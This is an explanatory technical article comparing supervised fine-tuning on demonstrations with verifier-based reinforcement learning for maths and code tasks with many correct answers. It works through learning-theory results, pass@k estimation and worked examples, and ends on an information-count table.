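# Imitation learning versus outcome-based training for mathematics and code, where many answers are correct

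## What are the two kinds of training, and what counts as a correct answer?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions well. For mathematics and programming, this further training has two main kinds. In imitation learning, the developer gives the model worked solutions and adjusts it to write similar ones. In outcome-based training, the model writes its own solutions, a checking program accepts or rejects each one, and the developer adjusts the model to write solutions more like those the program accepted.

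Many systems are trained by imitation first and then on outcomes. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) call this order standard in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*. The two kinds of training need different data and have different goals. The difference matters most where a question has many correct answers, as nearly every proof and programming task does. Which kind of training makes a given model better at such tasks, and under what conditions?

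### Training on demonstrations

Imitation learning is older than language models and owes much to robotics. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists among the early successes ALVINN, a small neural network from the 1980s that learned to drive a vehicle from camera images. The paper distinguishes behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's behaviour directly, from inferring the expert's goal and then pursuing it. Training a language model on written solutions is normally behavioural cloning. Imitation learning usually aims to match the expert, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) points out that it is not generally designed to surpass the expert.

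A demonstration is one correct (or at least good) answer to a training question, written by a person or a stronger model. A policy is the model viewed as a rule $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a question $x$. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

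The usual form of imitation for language models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It adjusts the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, to make the negative log-probability of the demonstrated answer as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose a demonstration has three tokens, and the model currently gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.09 and the loss is about 2.41. The middle token accounts for 1.61 of that, so training pushes hardest there.

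This formula doesn't measure whether the demonstration is correct. If the demonstration contains a mistake, SFT raises the probability of the mistake too. Since the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, raising the probability of the demonstrated answer lowers the combined probability of the others, some of which may be just as correct.

### Training on a verifier's verdict

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives as typical examples a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the right one), a check of the final answer, and a theorem prover. The verdict $V(x,y)$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model, and the outcome reward is the verdict on the whole rollout,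 so it arrives only at the end. A forty-line solution with one bad line gets a reward of 0, which doesn't show which line is wrong.

The objective is the expected verdict over training questions and over the model's own answers:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[V(x,y)\big].$$

When the reward is 0 or 1, this is the average success rate, the probability that a single rollout passes (*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, 2026).

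Reinforcement learning is the general term for learning from rewards for one's own actions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, named this version reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its mathematics verifier extracted the final answer from the model's text, compared it with an answer key, and gave ten points for a match and none otherwise. The full objective also subtracts a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

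The training data also differ. In the set-up of Pang and colleagues, RLVR needs only a question and an answer, while SFT also needs written-out reasoning, which is the expensive part when it comes from experts.

How does a string of zeros and ones change a model? The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *SpeCal* (2026), a paper from November 2026, still describes as widely used. The model answers the same question $G$ times and earns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Leaving aside some details that keep training stable, the update moves $\theta$ in the direction

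$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more probable. The size of the "advantage" $A_i$ determines how far to move, and its sign determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. If the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. On an easy problem with seven successes out of eight, each correct rollout gets only about +0.38, and the one failure gets about −2.65.

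If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable verifiers, notes that such groups are common and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm before GRPO, needed a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained scoring model to assign rewards, which RLVR replaces with the verifier.

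*DeepSeekMath* also writes SFT and GRPO as one formula, a weighted sum of gradients of log-probabilities. In SFT, the answers come from the demonstrator and every weight is 1, whereas in GRPO, the answers come from the model and the weights are the advantages, which can be negative. Outcome-based training can therefore directly lower the probability of an answer, but only if the model has produced it. SFT needs someone to supply the answers, but it can raise the probability of ones the model would almost never have found.

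### One theorem, many correct answers

*The Arithmetic of Even and Odd Numbers*, a textbook chapter for future schoolteachers, contains three proofs that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

One proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even uses last digits. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, an odd number ends in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and every combination of those digits gives an even last digit. Another proof uses pairing. An odd collection splits into pairs with one left over, so when two such collections are combined, the two leftovers make a pair. The last proof uses algebra to write the two odd numbers as $2n+1$ and $2m+1$ for whole numbers $n$ and $m$, so their sum is $2(n+m+1)$, which is even.

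A programmer might get the related task of writing a function that returns `True` if every pair of odd numbers from 1 to `n` has an even sum, and `False` otherwise. Here is one solution.

```python
def check(n):
    for a in range(1, n + 1, 2):
        for b in range(1, n + 1, 2):
            if (a + b) % 2 != 0:
                return False
    return True
```

Here is another, which looks at last digits and shares almost no text with it.

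```python
def check(n):
    odds = [k for k in range(1, n + 1) if k % 2 == 1]
    return all(str(a + b)[-1] in "02468" for a in odds for b in odds)
```

Both programs are correct, but neither is a proof, since each run covers finitely many pairs. The one-line program `return True` is also a solution. It gives the right output for every `n` because the theorem holds, so testing outputs cannot distinguish it from the other two.

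A formal proof is a proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. In Lean, a widely used language of this kind, the theorem can look like this:

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The two `obtain` lines use the definition of "odd" to write $m=2a+1$ and $n=2b+1$. The last line gives $a+b+1$ as half of the sum and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic procedure, `omega`. The proof in Lean's mathematical library, shown on LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity* page, instead does the final step by rewriting and reordering terms. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who wanted formal proofs to follow what a student would write on paper found the library's style too compressed and posted a much longer proof of a similar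 theorem about even numbers. Lean accepts any proof whose steps hold, whatever its style.

The answer set of a question is the set of all answers that count as correct:

$$\sigma(x)=\{\,y : y \text{ is a correct answer to } x\,\}.$$

The set of correct answers is usually enormous. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that correct solutions to an olympiad problem differ in approach, detail, wording, spacing and punctuation, and each combination is a separate text. What makes an answer correct, and how much of that a verifier can check, depends on the type of task.

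Some questions have one correct final number but many derivations. For example, a model can compute 1345 + 629 by adding column by column or by computing 1345 + 630 − 1. Both methods give 1974, and a verifier that compares only final answers treats every text ending in 1974 the same.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that comparing a program's text with a reference solution cannot work, because far too many different programs behave identically. They ran the programs instead. Their test collection, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, so the verifier checks a program's behaviour on only a handful of inputs.

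A formal theorem can have many proofs, and the proof checker examines each one in full. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, compare this to a board game, where a machine can also decide whether a line of play has won. A person or another model has to read informal proofs, like the three from the textbook, because they have no such checker.

So the set of answers a verifier accepts may differ from the set of correct answers. A derivation with two errors that cancel still ends in the correct answer, 1974, and a broken program can pass seven tests. Outcome-based training favours whatever the verifier accepts, which becomes a serious problem when the verifier is poor.

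### Copying the expert and being right

With many correct answers, writing like the expert and answering correctly become separate goals. A small calculation shows how far apart they can be.

Suppose the demonstrator proves the odd-number theorem by pairing 60% of the time, by algebra 30% and by last digits 10%, and always words each of the three proofs the same way. Averaged over many demonstrations, the SFT loss equals a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrator's policy. Only the 60/30/10 mixture minimizes this loss.

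A model that always gives the algebraic proof has a success rate of 100%, but its SFT loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to the pairing proof, which the demonstrator often uses. A second model that keeps the demonstrator's proportions but writes nonsense 5% of the time has a loss only 0.05 above the minimum. The second model is therefore far better by SFT loss, but the first scores higher with a verifier.

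The objective $J$ has no single best policy here, because any policy that keeps all its probability inside the answer set maximizes it, however that probability is divided among the answers. Matching the demonstrator exactly would give the demonstrator's success rate, so copying is a sound way to get correct answers when it works. But the task doesn't require an exact match, and Joshi and colleagues prove that matching can be impossible in cases where answering correctly is trivial.

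They conclude that imitation should aim to match the demonstrator's success rate, not the demonstrator's habits. If $s(\pi)$ is the success rate of a policy, the learner should reach $s(\pi)\ge s(\pi_{\text{demo}})-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, using any mixture of correct answers. This is hard to dispute for a user who wants one working program, but it is less obviously right for the schoolteacher. The textbook gives three proofs because a second-grader can follow the pairing argument but not the algebra, and a yes-or-no check of correctness doesn't measure that difference. Apart from matters of taste, variety also helps when the model gets more than one try.

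### One attempt or many

The standard measures here are pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is. If the success rate on a question is $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty tries.

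The formula applies to one question at a time, so applying it to an average over many questions can mislead. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 50% on a set of problems if one always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other solves each problem half of the time. With ten attempts per problem, the first model is still at 50% and the second is at 99.9%.

The exact value of $p$ is unknown, and Chen and colleagues warn that estimating it from a sample and putting the estimate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. They instead draw $n\ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random choice of $k$ of those answers includes a correct one. If one of ten answers is correct and $k=5$, this gives 0.50, whereas putting the estimate $p=0.1$ into the formula gives 0.41.

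A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker or a good test suite can do this easily. A person who wants one suggestion from a code editor and has no tests benefits more from a high pass@1.

### Methods that mix the two

Expert iteration samples answers from the model, keeps those the verifier accepts, fine-tunes on them as if they were demonstrations, and repeats. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), for example, each round generates proofs of a large collection of formal statements (16 per statement in the first round), checks them with Lean, and adds one accepted proof per solved statement to the next prover's training data.

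Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model instead of on human demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the term in the strict sense, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible choice. In work on language models, it often means ordinary SFT on solutions the teacher wrote.

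## Can a learner copy an expert who shows only one of many correct answers?

A demonstration shows one correct answer but not the others. For example, someone who has read only the pairing proof that two odd numbers have an even sum can't tell from it whether an examiner would also accept the proof by last digits. A learner trained on such examples must still answer new questions, so it has to assume something that connects them to the old ones. Joshi and colleagues compare two possible assumptions, one about how the expert behaves and the other about what makes an answer correct.

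In this set-up, the learner receives $m$ independent random questions with one demonstration for each. It has no verifier and gets no feedback on its own answers. A correctness rule $r$ gives $r(x,y)=1$ if $y$ is a correct answer to $x$ and 0 otherwise. The theory treats a whole answer as a single choice, so it does not account for errors that can accumulate as a model writes a long answer token by token.

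### Knowing the expert or knowing the rules

The demonstrator class $\Pi$ is the list of policies that the learner considers possible for the demonstrator, and the reward class $\mathcal R$ is the list of correctness rules it considers possible. Assuming a small demonstrator class means assuming that $\Pi$ is short and includes the demonstrator's exact policy. Assuming a small reward class means assuming that $\mathcal R$ is short and includes the true rule, while the demonstrator may behave in any way.

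The list of possible rules can be very long, because the results depend on the logarithm of its length. A network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32N}$ rules. The base-2 logarithm of that number is $32N$, so the logarithm of the list's length is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

For math homework, a demonstrator class would have to describe how particular students write, including which methods they prefer and how they word each step, while a reward class only has to describe which answers a marker accepts. In slides for an October 2025 talk, Joshi and colleagues call a small demonstrator class "often unrealistic".

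If the demonstrator is always correct, the assumption about rules is strictly weaker than the assumption about policies. Each policy in $\Pi$ defines a rule that accepts exactly the answers to which the policy gives positive probability, so the list of these rules is no longer than $\Pi$. The list includes the demonstrator's rule, which accepts only correct answers because the demonstrator never errs. This rule may be stricter than the true one, but a learner that satisfies it also satisfies the true one. So any method that works with a short list of rules also works with a short list of demonstrators.

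Converting in the other direction, from rules to demonstrators, makes the list much longer. Suppose a rule accepts three answers to each of ten questions. Even if each demonstrator chooses evenly among some subset of the correct answers, there are seven non-empty subsets per question, and so $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, possible demonstrators for that one rule. If demonstrators may also prefer some answers to others, there are infinitely many.

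Copying the demonstrator accurately can be impossible even when the list contains only one rule for which answers are correct. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and both are always correct, so any learner has a 100% success rate before it sees any data. Now let there be $2m$ equally likely questions, and let the demonstrator always give the same arbitrarily chosen answer to each one. After $m$ demonstrations, the learner has seen at most half of the questions and can only guess the demonstrator's answers to the rest. Joshi and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. For some set of demonstrator choices, the average distance is at least 1/4, because at least half of the questions are unseen and the average mismatch on those is 1/2. No fixed number of demonstrations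 is enough in general, because for any $m$ there can be $2m$ questions.

### When maximum likelihood works

SFT looks for the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. In statistics this is maximum likelihood, and over a list of policies it means choosing

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

If the demonstrator is on the list and always correct, this works well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's success rate satisfies

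$$s(\pi_{\text{demo}})-s(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m},$$

where the logarithm is natural. With 1,000 possible demonstrators, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the learner's error is at most 6.4%. A list of a million demonstrators raises the bound only to 10.5%.

The proof first shows that maximum likelihood brings the learner's policy close to the demonstrator's in squared Hellinger distance, which is $\sum_y(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)})^2$, where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator give to answer $y$. If the demonstrator never errs, $q(y)=0$ for every wrong answer, so each wrong answer adds exactly $p(y)$ to the sum. The total probability that the learner gives to wrong answers therefore can't exceed this squared distance. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the bound is weaker, of order $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/m}$ in the worst case.

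### Two ways for it to fail

Now suppose the learner has only a short list of rules. Maximum likelihood still needs a list of policies to choose from, and the natural list contains every policy that always satisfies at least one of the rules.

Joshi and colleagues show that choosing a policy by maximum likelihood can fail with just two possible rules. For every question, one rule accepts only the answer 0, and the other accepts both 0 and 1. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is 0, and both rules fit the data. Suppose a policy answers 0 on every question in the training set and 1 on every other question. It always satisfies the permissive rule, so it is a candidate, and it gives every demonstration probability 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood. But it is correct only on the training questions. With 10,000 equally likely questions and 100 demonstrations, its success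 rate is at most 1%. For any fixed number of demonstrations, a large enough pool of questions brings this rate arbitrarily close to zero.

The policy that always answers 0 is always correct, but it has the same likelihood, so likelihood alone gives no reason to prefer it. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary classification, where each question has one right answer, because a seriously wrong rule soon conflicts with an example. If the list of possible rules is short, any rule that fits enough data is therefore nearly right. When there are many correct answers, a rule that is too permissive never conflicts with a correct demonstration, no matter how many the learner sees.

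One possible fix is to keep only one policy for each rule, the one that chooses evenly among the answers the rule accepts. This puts permissive rules at a disadvantage because they spread their probability over more answers. In the two-rule example, the strict rule gives each demonstration probability 1 and the permissive rule gives it 1/2, so maximum likelihood correctly selects the strict rule.

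But the same preference for strict rules can pick the wrong one. Let there be a single question and two rules. Rule 1 accepts an answer $y^*$ and 99 others, $a_1,\dots,a_{99}$. Rule 2 accepts $y^*$ and 100 entirely different others, $b_1,\dots,b_{100}$. Rule 2 is true, and the demonstrator always answers $y^*$. After $m$ demonstrations, the likelihoods are

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^m\ \text{for rule 1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\tfrac{1}{101}\right)^m\ \text{for rule 2}.$$

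Maximum likelihood therefore selects rule 1, and the learner samples uniformly from that rule's 100 answers, of which only $y^*$ is correct. Its success rate is 1%, even though the training data contains a correct answer to this same question $m$ times. More data strengthens the mistaken preference for rule 1. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood of rule 1 is about 21,000 times that of rule 2. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes the success rate arbitrarily small.

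This failure comes from the learner's assumption that the expert chooses evenly among correct answers, not from a tie. The earlier guarantee requires the expert's policy to be on the learner's list, so it doesn't apply when the real expert has a favourite. The even-choice learner still has a weak guarantee. After roughly $(\log|\mathcal R|+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, it gives some correct answer a probability of at least $1/\kappa$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, where $\kappa$ is the largest number of answers that any rule accepts for one question. For written proofs, $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, so the guarantee is of little use to anyone who wants a single answer.

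### A learner that hedges

The answer 0 satisfies both rules in the first example, and $y^*$ satisfies both in the second. A learner that chose an answer that satisfied the largest number of possible rules would have been right from the start.

The simplest learner of this kind discards every rule that rejects a demonstration and gives the answer that most of the remaining rules accept. It can only be wrong when no answer satisfies all the remaining rules, and then any demonstration removes at least one of them. So it makes at most $|\mathcal R|-1$ mistakes, but the actual number can be close to that. In ordinary classification, each mistake by a majority learner removes at least half of the list. Here a mistake may remove only one or two rules, because most of them may accept both the learner's wrong answer and the demonstration. Joshi and colleagues construct classes where the number of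 mistakes grows in proportion to $|\mathcal R|$, which is exponential in the number of parameters.

Their solution is to attach weights to the rules:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, add up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer, and output the answer with the largest total.
3. Look at the demonstration, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to 0.
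4. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer. Leave the weight of a rule that accepts both as it was.

This method differs from a majority vote by doubling the influence of the rules under which the learner's answer would have been wrong. The learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong, so it does this in case one of those rules is true.

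A run with four rules and three questions shows the effect. The possible answers are 0 and 1, and ties go to 0. Rule D is the true rule and accepts only 1 for all three questions, so the expert always demonstrates 1.

| Round | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D (true) | Weight for 0 | Weight for 1 | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts 0; weight 1 | accepts 0 and 1; weight 1 | accepts 0 and 1; weight 1 | accepts 1; weight 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 (wrong) |
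| 2 | removed | accepts 0; weight 1 | accepts 0 and 1; weight 1 | accepts 1; weight 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 (correct) |
| 3 | removed | removed | accepts 0; weight 1 | accepts 1; weight 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) |

In round 1, the learner breaks the tie by answering 0. The demonstration removes rule A, leaves the weights of B and C unchanged, and doubles the weight of D. In round 2, D's extra weight makes the learner answer 1. The demonstration then removes B, and no weight doubles because C and D both accept the learner's answer. In round 3, D outweighs C, and the demonstration removes C.

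The majority learner would have counted 3 against 3, then 2 against 2, then 1 against 1. With the same tie-breaking, it would have been wrong all three times, which is the maximum under its bound for four rules.

The proof that the weighted learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes is short. After the learner has answered and seen the demonstration in some round, sort the rules into groups by which of the two answers they accept:

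- $g$ is the total weight of rules that accept only the demonstration.
- $b$ is the total weight of rules that accept both.
- $\ell$ is the total weight of rules that accept only the learner's answer.

Some rules may accept neither. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so $\ell+b\ge g+b$, and hence $\ell\ge g$. The update doubles $g$, keeps $b$ and deletes everything else, so the new total is

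$$2g+b\ \le\ g+\ell+b,$$

which is no more than the old total. The total starts at $|\mathcal R|$ and therefore never exceeds it. Meanwhile the true rule accepts every demonstration, so the learner never removes it, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total. So $2^M\le|\mathcal R|$, which means $M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|$.

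When both answers are the same, as in rounds 2 and 3 of the run, $g$ and $\ell$ are zero and the argument still holds. With a million rules, the weighted learner makes at most 19 mistakes, while the general bound for the majority learner is 999,999 mistakes.

The learner may never discover which rule is true. In the earlier example with a strict and a permissive rule, the learner can't tell which rule holds if it sees only zeros, but it answers 0 and is right under both. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover the reward that explains the expert's behaviour, which can be impossible from demonstrations alone.

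### How many demonstrations it needs

The mistake bound applies to a stream of questions. To get a policy for new questions, the learner runs through the $m$ demonstrations once and stores the policy it was using at each step. For every new question, it picks one of these $m$ policies at random. If all demonstrations are correct, the error is then of order

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal R|+\log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

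This formula does not include the number of possible answers or the number of correct ones. The guarantee also holds if a teacher chooses each demonstration after seeing the earlier ones, for example by always showing the least informative correct proof.

An imperfect demonstrator requires a gentler update, because a single bad demonstration would otherwise remove the true rule for good. For yes-or-no rules, the learner multiplies a rule's weight by $1-\gamma$ if the rule rejects the demonstration and by $1+\gamma$ if it rejects the learner's answer, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the demonstrator's success rate and the best possible one. Leaving out the term for $\delta$, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most an amount of order

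$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|\mathcal R|}{m}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{m}.$$

Ignoring constants, with $\log|\mathcal R|=10$ and 10,000 demonstrations, a perfect demonstrator gives an error of roughly 0.1%. If every question has a correct answer but the demonstrator gets 10% of them wrong, the square-root term alone adds roughly 1% on top of the demonstrator's own errors.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general when the learner gives a single answer. Their example has one question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, and the demonstrator gives the correct one with probability $1/2+2\varepsilon$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator, the learner has to find out which answer is more common. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that means telling a 52/48 split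 from a 48/52 split, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2=10{,}000$ demonstrations. The difficulty disappears if the learner may give both answers.

The idea of weighting possible rewards is older than this theory. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) studied an apprentice that watches an expert act in an environment with an unknown reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted combination of known features and treated learning as a repeated game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. They showed that the apprentice can substantially outperform the expert, and they tested their method on a toy video game.

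Joshi and colleagues argue that the 2007 method can already learn from a short list of rules if each possible correctness rule is treated as a feature. Its error is then of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/m}$, so the dependence on $\log|\mathcal R|$ isn't new. The newer method improves on this guarantee when the demonstrator is always correct. With $\log|\mathcal R|=10$ and a target error of 1%, and again ignoring constants, it needs about 1,000 demonstrations, while the older guarantee requires 100,000.

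The newer learner is also simpler to run, at least in theory, because it updates its weights once per demonstration. The older method goes back over the data to estimate how the current policy does under every possible reward. According to *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), it needs on the order of $\log(d)/\varepsilon^2$ iterations with $d$ features, and *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) notes that it has to run reinforcement learning in its inner loop.

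### What the guarantee takes for granted

The learner has to know a list of rules that includes the true one. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, show how badly the learner can do without such a list. They object to the way Joshi and colleagues score the learner when no rule fits all the demonstrations. That score uses the rule that accepts the most demonstrations, but a rule may do so because it accepts many answers, including wrong ones. Pour and colleagues instead score the learner against the actual set of correct answers.

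Their example has one question, three possible answers and three rules, under which the correct answers are {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} respectively. If one of these rules is true, an optimal learner makes at most one mistake, however long the sequence.

Now suppose no rule is always true and each demonstration is 1, 2 or 3 at random. Over 900 rounds, the learner must give some answer at least 300 times. Say it gives each answer 300 times. Unknown to the learner, the answer set is {1, 2} when the demonstration is 1 or 2, and {3} when it is 3. The learner's 300 answers of 3 are wrong about two thirds of the time, and its 600 answers of 1 or 2 are wrong about one third of the time, for about 400 mistakes. The rule {1, 2} misdescribes the answer set in only about 300 rounds. This gap of 100 grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No learner can avoid a gap of this size, because the same demonstrations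 could have come from answer sets that make 1 or 2 the bad choice. Better experts wouldn't help, because every demonstration here is already correct.

Whether the list is finite also matters. Pour and colleagues extend the mistake bound to infinite classes, but the number of demonstrations needed for such classes can grow like $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ when questions have up to $\ell$ correct answers, according to *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026).

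Computation is a bigger obstacle to using the method. A direct implementation stores a weight for every rule, and even a network with ten 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{320}$ rules, or about $10^{96}$. For each question, the learner must also search for the answer with the most total weight from the rules. If answers are 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts to search. The theory covers the number of demonstrations but not the computation needed for this search.

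That omission matters greatly for formal proofs. If Lean checks the answers, the learner already knows the rule, so the list has one member and $\log|\mathcal R|=0$. According to the theory, the learner then needs no demonstrations, since it can output any proof that Lean accepts. In practice, the difficulty is finding such a proof, and demonstrations can help by showing where to look. The theory fits better when the learner doesn't know the rule for new questions, as with informal proofs or numerical problems whose answer key covers only the training set.

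Nobody trains language models with the weight-update learner, but some methods resemble it. Joshi and colleagues describe their own approach and that of Syed and Schapire as alternating between finding a reward that separates the demonstrator from the current learner and improving the learner under that reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) does something similar with two models. It uses reinforcement learning to train a critic to tell expert answers from the policy's answers, and to train the policy to write answers that look like the expert's. This method needs no verifier for the task, but it has no comparable guarantee.

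*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if every expert text counts as good and every model text counts as bad, the critic in this approach learns to recognize the expert's style instead of good reasoning. Its method therefore counts a model's solution as good when the final answer matches the expert's. It also adds corrupted expert solutions as bad examples, so that the expert's style appears in both good and bad examples.

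The weight-update learner has the same problem. Its guarantee covers every rule on the list that all the demonstrations satisfy. If "written in the expert's style" is one of those rules, the learner has to satisfy it too, and the method becomes closer to copying. Its advantage over copying depends on whether someone can write a list of rules that are mostly about correctness.

### Does this failure reach real fine-tuning?

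Neither counterexample looks much like a language model. The first depends on a policy that answers 0 on every question in the training data and 1 on every other question. The theorem shows only that some policy with maximum likelihood fails, and the policy that always answers 0 has maximum likelihood too. Which of them SFT produces depends on the network's structure, the starting model and the training procedure, and the theorem covers none of these. A network trained only on zeros would most likely keep answering 0.

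The even-choice example applies even less directly to language models. Its learner must spread its probability evenly over everything a rule accepts, whereas a language model can put nearly all its probability on $y^*$. SFT on a thousand copies of $y^*$ would push the model to do that, and its success rate would approach 100%.

A more realistic worry is that a model that can't fit everything in its demonstrations may learn to make avoidable mistakes. The model described earlier, which copies the demonstrator's mixture of three odd-number proofs but writes nonsense 5% of the time, has an SFT loss only 0.05 above the minimum. Suppose a network can represent only that policy and one other, which gives the algebraic proof 98% of the time and each of the other two proofs 1% of the time. The second policy is always correct, but its expected loss is about 2.3 above the minimum. With enough demonstrations,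 maximum likelihood will select the policy that sometimes writes nonsense.

Real networks have far more freedom than this, and a large pretrained model may match the expert's habits and also be correct. The concern is greater when the model is small and when the demonstrations vary in ways that have little to do with correctness, such as when many people wrote them. The amount of data also matters. For a network with a billion 32-bit parameters, $\log_2|\Pi|$ can be as large as 32 billion, so the guarantee for maximum likelihood isn't useful for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand solutions. The bound for the weight-update learner has the same weakness if its rules come from a network of that size.

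Joshi and colleagues suggest that SFT may sometimes disappoint because the available model and data make it impossible to match the demonstrator's distribution, but they report no experiments. A direct test would train one transformer as a policy and use another to represent the possible correctness rules, giving both the same demonstrations. The researchers leave open that comparison, which reward class to choose, and how to use what the model learned in pretraining.

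## Does a demonstration teach more than a verifier's yes or no?

In the simplest case, an expert's demonstration gives a learner much more information than a verifier, which reports only whether the learner's own answer is correct. Suppose a question has one correct answer among $N$ equally likely candidates. A demonstration removes all the uncertainty, which amounts to $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A verdict has only two possible outcomes, so it gives at most one bit, and less when the learner can nearly predict the outcome.

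With $N=1{,}000$, a demonstration gives about 10 bits of information. The verdict on a first guess gives about 0.011 bits, because it is almost certain to be "no". A learner that never repeats a guess needs about 500 guesses on average to find the answer that one demonstration would show.

### Counting bits when several answers are correct

Now let $s$ of the $N$ answers be correct, with every set of $s$ answers equally likely, and let the demonstrator pick one of the correct answers at random. Part of the information in a demonstration then concerns the demonstrator's choice, and only the rest concerns which answers are correct. That useful part is

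$$\log_2\frac{N}{s}\ \text{bits from a demonstration}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h\!\left(\frac{s}{N}\right)\ \text{bits from a verdict on one guess},$$

where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$.

| Correct answers out of 1,000 | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
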